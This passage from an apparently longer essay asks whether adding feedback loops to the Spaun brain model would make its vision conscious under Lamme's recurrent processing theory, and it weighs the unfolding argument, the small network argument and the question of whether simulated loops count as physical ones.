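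Measuring reaction times would also require a change in method. Each symbol occupies a fixed 300 ms, and Spaun waits for a question mark before it answers, so a delay of 10 or 20 ms in IT would not show up in its response time. The experimenter would have to let the model answer as soon as it recognised the digit, or measure the delay in IT. In LVis, covering half of an object lengthened the interval between IT's first response and the correct answer from about 10 processing cycles to 15, or from about 10 ms to 15 ms. The delays are longer in real brains, where responses to a partly covered object appear 50 to 100 ms later than responses to the same object in full view, according to the studies that Kang and colleagues cite.

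The experiment in which people saw the obstacle first would work on Spaun too. Spaun would see a block by itself, then a blank, then a digit behind the same block. Activity in the published Spaun's visual areas would fade during the blank, so the preview should not change how they process the digit. Adding feedback among the visual areas would not change this much if the feedback were weak enough to let activity from the block fade. The preview should help only if Spaun stored the block in working memory and that memory could influence the visual areas. The test would distinguish between feedback from IT and feedback from outside the visual hierarchy.

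Feedback could help Spaun recognize digits but make it worse at reproducing handwriting in the copying task. Feedback based on what digits usually look like cannot distinguish a stray mark from an unusual pen stroke. If someone writes a 2 with an odd hook at the top, IT's representation may omit the hook, and the feedback would then weaken V1's response to it as if it were a stray mark.

Training on noisy digits or adding feedforward layers might improve Spaun's scores by a similar amount, so better scores alone would not show that the loop was responsible. A fair comparison would include the published Spaun retrained on the same noisy images, and a deeper feedforward version with as many processing steps as the loop provides. The most direct test would set g to 0 in the finished model while a digit is in view, to see whether V1's late activity and the improvement disappear together. An experimenter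 can do this at any chosen millisecond without affecting the first sweep, which is not reliably possible with a magnetic pulse to a person's head.

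## Whether added loops could make a difference to consciousness

Raising the feedback share g from 0 to 0.5 would give Spaun's visual areas the two-way exchange that recurrent processing theory requires. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* states the theory as a general rule that any system is phenomenally conscious if and only if it feeds information back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. By that rule, Spaun would begin to see consciously as soon as the feedback began.

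The rule sets no minimum strength for feedback. With g at 0.001, IT would supply a thousandth of V4's activity, probably less than the random variation in V4's spikes, but the conclusion would be the same as with g at 0.5. Someone who finds this hard to accept could add to the rule that experience comes in degrees, or that it begins only when feedback changes what the visual areas represent.

Many supporters already hold that recurrent loops are enough for consciousness only under certain background conditions. Closer To Truth's *Lamme's Recurrent Processing Theory* quotes Ned Block's formula, "the active recurrent loops in perceptual areas plus background conditions". So a supporter could grant that Spaun had the right loop and still decline to call its sight conscious. But without a complete list of the conditions, supporters cannot use the theory to rule out that its sight would be conscious.

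If the theory did imply that Spaun with added loops was conscious, a reader who is certain that a digit-reading program has no experiences would count this against the claim that recurrence is sufficient for consciousness. That certainty doesn't come from any observation of Spaun. Spaun's behaviour couldn't support the theory's implication either, because Spaun would read clean digits about as well as before and would still have no way to report an experience.

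### Unfolding a loop into a chain

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) contend in *The Unfolding Argument* that this difficulty is general, and that no experiment on any system could support a theory that identifies consciousness with loops. They start from the mathematical fact that for any network with loops, some network without loops can do the same things.

When the loop runs for a fixed number of steps, T, the replacement is easy to build. At each step the network computes its new activity h from its previous activity and the current input x:

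```
h_t = f( W h_(t−1) + U x_t )        t = 1, 2, ..., T
```

W holds the weights of the loop, U holds the weights of the input, and f is the neurons' response curve. To remove the loop, make a fresh copy of the neurons for every step and connect each copy to the next:

```
layer 1    h¹ = f( W h⁰ + U x_1 )
layer 2    h² = f( W h¹ + U x_2 )
...
layer T    hᵀ = f( W hᵀ⁻¹ + U x_T )
```

Both networks start from the same activity and apply the same formula with the same weights at each step, so they end with the same result. *Going in circles is the way forward* calls this unrolling the network in space.

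A simplified denoising loop between Spaun's V4 and IT shows what changes. Let a picture of a 2 with a speck beside it set V4's activity, x₀, and then let the loop run ten times:

```
x_t = 0.8 x_(t−1) + 0.2 B A x_(t−1)
```

A holds the upward weights from V4 to IT, and B holds the downward weights. As before, suppose that IT returns the 2 at full strength and the speck not at all. Each step multiplies the 2 by 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and the speck by 0.8. After ten steps, the 2 is unchanged and the speck has shrunk to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its original size.

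The unfolded version has ten stages, each with its own copies of IT and V4, and it also leaves 11% of the speck. Because this example is linear, one can multiply the ten stages together in advance to get a single matrix that takes V4's first activity straight to its last.

| Version | Units | Connections | Speck left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, run ten times | 350 | 30,300 | 11% |
| Chain of ten stages | 3,800 | 303,000 | 11% |
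| One merged step | 600 | 90,000 | 11% |

Most real networks are nonlinear, so one cannot merge their steps by multiplication. Doerig and colleagues rely instead on a theorem that a large enough feedforward network can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. The feedforward network that replaces the loop therefore need not follow the loop's steps.

### The dilemma

Their argument has four premises:

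1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that are based on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, some feedforward system has the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart without looking at their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

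Spaun with the denoising loop and Spaun with the chain draw the same digits and make the same mistakes. If both could be conscious, recurrence is not necessary for consciousness and the theory is false. If only the looped version could be, no experiment could show it, and the only reason to believe it would be prior belief in the theory. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such a theory is either false or outside science.

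They also describe a person whose surgeon replaces the brain's sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same spikes as the original tissue, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. The person still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to their ears. A supporter of the theory would have to deny that this person hears anything, despite what they say.

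The argument also works in reverse, by adding loops that do nothing useful. Doerig and colleagues describe how to insert a recurrent network into a feedforward one and then cancel its effect with further layers. In Spaun, a recurrent group of neurons could scramble V4's 300 values, and a feedforward layer could put them back in order before they reached IT. Spaun would behave exactly as it does now, but if a loop in the visual areas were enough for consciousness, the change would have made it conscious. Lamme could reasonably exclude this loop because it does nothing to organise what Spaun sees, but that reason depends on what the loop does, not just on whether it exists.

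Doerig and colleagues mainly criticize integrated information theory, which measures consciousness with a number called φ that is zero for every feedforward system. But they also name Lamme's theory as a target, and Doerig, Schurger and Herzog's conference abstract *The Unfolding Argument* (2018) is directed at recurrent processing itself. It gives the knee-jerk reflex as an everyday example of a loop that works without consciousness. This is a weaker objection to Lamme's theory, which concerns loops between sensory areas.

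*Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020), a blog summary of a proposed set of tests for theories of consciousness, lists this argument as the second test. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) attributes the problem to the missing link between structure and behaviour. If the process that supposedly generates consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour, nobody can test the theory's predictions directly.

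This damages Lamme's theory more on some readings than on others. Doerig and colleagues exempt theories about functions, such as global workspace theory, from their argument. They sketch a feedforward workspace in which each layer copies its contents to the next and other processes can read those contents from any layer, so information is still available everywhere without a loop.

Lamme has allowed that algorithmic recurrence may be enough. The chain of ten stages has it, because it repeats the same operation with the same weights, so on that reading both versions of Spaun count as recurrent and the chain is no counterexample. The merged step is still a problem, because it cleans up the picture just as well without repeating anything. A theorist could avoid this too by saying that only the function matters, such as organising a scene into objects. All three versions would then have equal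 standing, but the theory would no longer require recurrence, which would just be how brains happen to perform that function.

### Cost, time and damage

One reply is that nobody could build an unfolded brain. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that it might take "supra-astronomical resources" to unroll a human-sized network over even a few hundred milliseconds. That seems too high if the layers are simply copied for each time step, because the number of neurons then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. With 100 billion neurons and steps of 1 ms, 300 ms would take 300 copies, or 30 trillion neurons. That is too many to fit in a skull, but it is not an astronomical number. Ten seconds of Spaun would take 10,000 copies of 2.5 million neurons, or 25 billion, provided that each copy also passed its voltages and synaptic currents to the next.

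Doerig and colleagues accept that feedforward networks usually need more resources than recurrent ones, though they give image recognition as an exception. They argue that brains have loops because loops save resources, so recurrence may be a good sign of consciousness in people without being what consciousness consists of.

Another reply is that a loop can keep running for as long as input arrives, while a chain of ten stages stops after ten steps. If the picture stayed in view, Spaun's loop could reduce the speck to about 1% in ten more steps, but the chain would need another ten stages. The two are therefore equivalent only up to a number of steps chosen in advance. This is a real difference in what the systems could do, but it is harder to see why it should matter to an experience that lasts a fraction of a second. At 10 ms a stage, a chain of 15 would last as long as each of Spaun's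 pictures. *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, a forum post, points out that the reply also makes consciousness depend on events that never happen.

The two versions differ more clearly when they are damaged. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* notes that unrolled systems match their originals only under identical conditions, tend to diverge when someone intervenes on them, and cannot repair themselves. In the denoising example, suppose an experimenter cuts one bundle of downward connections from IT to V4. The loop uses that bundle at every step, so the 2 shrinks along with the speck, falling to 11% of its strength. The chain has ten such bundles and loses only one, so the 2 keeps 80% of its strength.

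Doerig and colleagues treat magnetic pulses and electrodes as further inputs, which a feedforward network could also learn to handle. An experimenter who cut all ten bundles in the chain would get the same result as in the loop, but choosing the right ten requires looking inside the network, which their third premise rules out. So damage can reveal whether a system has a loop, but not whether the loop comes with an experience, which is what the theory needs to establish.

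### Evidence from inside the brain

The most important disagreement is about the fourth premise. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about a defence of integrated information theory, reports the objection that the argument assumes behaviourism and functionalism from the start. The defenders say that researchers comparing a human with a black box may take into account what they know about the human's internal structure. Lamme's view that brain evidence deserves as much weight as behaviour leads to a similar reply. If recurrence and reported experience go together in enough human experiments, recurrence can become evidence of experience in its own right.

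This reply has some force, because the premises, applied strictly, would rule out nearly every theory about what happens inside the head, and few researchers would accept that. A sufficiently large feedforward network could imitate a person without containing anything like a workspace, just as the merged step contains nothing like ten rounds of denoising. A workspace theorist who denied that this network was conscious would then face the same dilemma.

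Human experiments, however, cannot show whether an experience depends on the loop between visual areas or on the grouping of features that the loop performs, because the two occur together in a human brain. A mask or magnetic pulse that interrupts the loop also interrupts the grouping. The two occur separately only in systems like the chain. Allowing brain evidence therefore makes Lamme's theory testable in people but does not settle how to extend it to Spaun.

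Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) make this argument against integrated information theory in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. If consciousness depends on φ but behaviour does not, consciousness has no effect on what people say, even about their own experiences. Yet the theory takes those experiences as its starting point. Herzog et al. call the resulting position dissociative epiphenomenalism.

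This objection applies less to Lamme because his theory does not start from axioms about experience. He needs reports to be reliable only in ordinary brains, where recurrent processing helps produce them. He would still have to explain why the person with the feedforward implant describes the rain so well.

### A loop of two neurons

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) raise a different objection in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. They observe that two neurons connected to each other form a recurrent system. If recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, those two neurons are conscious, a conclusion almost nobody wants to accept.

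They find equally small networks for rival proposals. Three neurons firing in synchrony are enough for theories based on synchrony, and seven are enough for a network that settles into a stable "resonant" state and can learn. They then consider what a theorist might add to exclude such cases:

| Proposed addition | Reply |
|---|---|
| Attention | A few more cells can supply it as an extra input |
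| Cognition | A pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people do, presumably without consciousness |
| A large number of neurons | Ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no better a candidate than three |
| Complex connections | Nine neurons in three loosely linked clusters can meet one published criterion |

Herzog and colleagues still regard recurrence as part of the answer, because neurons respond and settle quickly, and a brain needs loops to hold on to a stimulus for the hundreds of milliseconds that conscious perception may take. They ask theorists to specify what kind of connections, or how much complexity, would complete the answer.

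The alternative is to accept that small networks have a faint consciousness, a position that Herzog and colleagues attribute to Lamme. This leads towards panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere or nearly everywhere in nature. It also raises the question of how small experiences combine. If two conscious groups of three neurons become connected, do they share one experience, keep two, or form several new ones?

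Spaun with feedback would raise this question on a larger scale. If each of the 300 units in V4 were connected to each of the 50 units in IT and back again, they would form 15,000 mutually connected pairs. The bare rule applies to each pair as well as to the whole, and it doesn't determine whether Spaun would have one experience of the digit 2 or 15,000 experiences with almost no content.

### Lamme's missing ingredient

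In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), Lamme concedes that two reciprocally connected neurons already show the difference between feedforward and recurrent processing, and that a third is enough to distinguish local from global recurrence. He does not think rival theories do any better, because a few lines of code can model attention, working memory or metacognition (the monitoring of one's own thinking), and versions of these functions exist throughout the animal kingdom and perhaps in plants.

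According to the passages quoted in *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, he concludes that the leading theories endorse a limited panpsychism, in which all animals and possibly plants are conscious, or at least have both conscious and unconscious processing. Theorists can accept this or look for a missing ingredient that sets a lower limit on which beings or devices have experiences. His other work suggests two candidates for this ingredient, and a two-layer loop added between V4 and IT in Spaun would be a convenient test of both.

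One candidate is perceptual organisation, which *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* treats as the function that marks the change from unconscious to conscious sight. An experimenter could test for it in Spaun with the textured square from Lamme's monkey experiments, checking whether a unit responds more strongly when the lines in its patch of the image belong to the square. The loop would probably fail this test because it does not reach V1, where Lamme found the late signal, and because an IT trained only on digits would push any texture towards the nearest digit. Many of Spaun's V1 units might also receive the whole image, so they would have no small patch to test.

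A builder could fix all of this by extending the feedback to V1, giving the units small patches and training the network on textures. Spaun might then pass, but an unfolded version would too, because its last copy of V1 would give the same responses. Perceptual organisation also doesn't clearly set a minimum network size. Two edge detectors and one higher neuron that strengthens both when they fire together already do a little grouping, so Lamme would have to say how much organisation is enough.

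The other candidate is the chemistry of the biological reading, in particular NMDA receptors. The Amsterdam thesis *The role of recurrent processing and NMDA receptor functioning* (2025) reports that animal studies have linked these receptors to recurrent processing, although researchers have hardly explored the connection in human consciousness. Lamme's 2020 paper cites a study by Meuwese and colleagues in which ketamine, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, impaired people's ability to combine visual features. We would expect this if the receptors help the brain carry feedback, whether or not they contribute anything else to experience.

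If the receptors matter because of their effects on signals, a more detailed simulation than Spaun could include those effects, and the V4–IT loop might qualify after some improvement. If their chemistry itself matters, the lower limit excludes every simulated loop, however detailed, but anyone who holds this view must explain why the chemistry matters apart from its effects on signals.

Both candidates therefore lead back to the earlier dilemma. If consciousness requires a particular function, feedforward networks can also meet that requirement, and if it requires a physical ingredient, behaviour cannot confirm the requirement.

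### Whether a simulated loop is a loop

Spaun runs on conventional computers, which have no wires between V1 and IT. A processor fetches the numbers that describe each group of neurons from memory, calculates their next values, and stores the results. The feedback share g is also a number in memory. With g at 0, the program could run the same instructions on the same circuits as with g at 0.5 and multiply the downward signals by zero, so changing one stored value could determine whether Spaun satisfies the bare rule.

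Whether a simulated loop could make a difference to consciousness depends on what consciousness requires. For a computational functionalist, a simulated loop is a real loop, just as a simulated addition of 2 and 3 really gives 5.

*From cacophony to hierarchy*, published in September 2026, separates this reading of Lamme's theory from one about physical causes. On the physical reading, consciousness depends on the parts of a system physically influencing one another, as lower and higher visual areas do in a brain, and describing that influence in software is not enough. It makes a similar point about "ignition", the sudden spread of activity in workspace theory, by comparing it with a fire. A simulation of a fire leaves out the self-sustaining chain of causes that makes a real fire burn.

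Current AI hardware does poorly on the physical reading. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, the transistors in a graphics chip do not constrain one another the way the algorithm's parts do, but act in sequence as a fixed schedule moves data between memory and processor. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* also expresses doubt that today's digital computers could implement, or even simulate, recurrence as intricate as the brain's. That doubt concerns scale, but three sets of downward connections in Spaun would not be hard to simulate.

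Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout more closely. Their artificial spiking neurons can run in parallel, each with its own timing. Some designs store a connection's strength in the same component that carries its signal. On such a chip, Spaun's connections from IT to V4 and back could each have a physical counterpart.

| Version of Spaun | If the right computation is enough | If physical loops are necessary |
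|---|---|---|
| Published model | Not recurrent in its visual areas | Not recurrent in its visual areas |
| Feedback added, conventional computer | Recurrent | Not recurrent, or only in a coarse description |
| Feedback unfolded into identical stages, any hardware | Recurrent | The added loop is gone |
| Feedback added, neuromorphic chip | Recurrent | Recurrent, if each connection is physical |

"Recurrent" in the table means only that the version meets this one requirement. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. Running Spaun with feedback on a neuromorphic chip would make it more like a brain, but it would still have no body to keep alive.

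The "coarse description" in the table comes from a middle position that *From cacophony to hierarchy* also considers. One can look at larger modules instead of individual transistors, and ask whether each module depends on the others, whether a change to one spreads widely, and whether the whole breaks down when the links between them are cut. Simulated Spaun partly meets these criteria, because the memory cells that hold V4's values affect those that hold IT's, which then affect V4's again, but a shared processor carries every influence.

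The report's stricter standard requires simultaneous influence in both directions, "not merely sequential feedback". But signals take several milliseconds to travel between brain areas, so no area influences another instantly. A simulation can also update V4 and IT in the same time step, each from the other's previous value. The difference between the brain and the simulation is then how the influence travels, and a supporter of the physical reading has to explain why influence carried by a wire counts but influence passed through computer memory does not.

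*Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism* raises a further problem for physical loops. If neuron A makes B fire, and B then makes A fire again, the events happen in the order A, B, A, B. Each event causes only later ones, so over time even a brain is a feedforward chain. It is a loop only in the sense that the first and third events happen in the same neuron. Damage to that neuron would affect both events, but it is not obvious why an experience should depend on reusing a cell instead of passing the signal to an identical copy.

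The physical reading also brings back the problem of testing. If a laboratory moved a version of Spaun with added feedback loops from a supercomputer to a neuromorphic chip that reproduced every spike, then on this reading Spaun might consciously see a 2 for the first time, but its arm would draw the same 2 as before.
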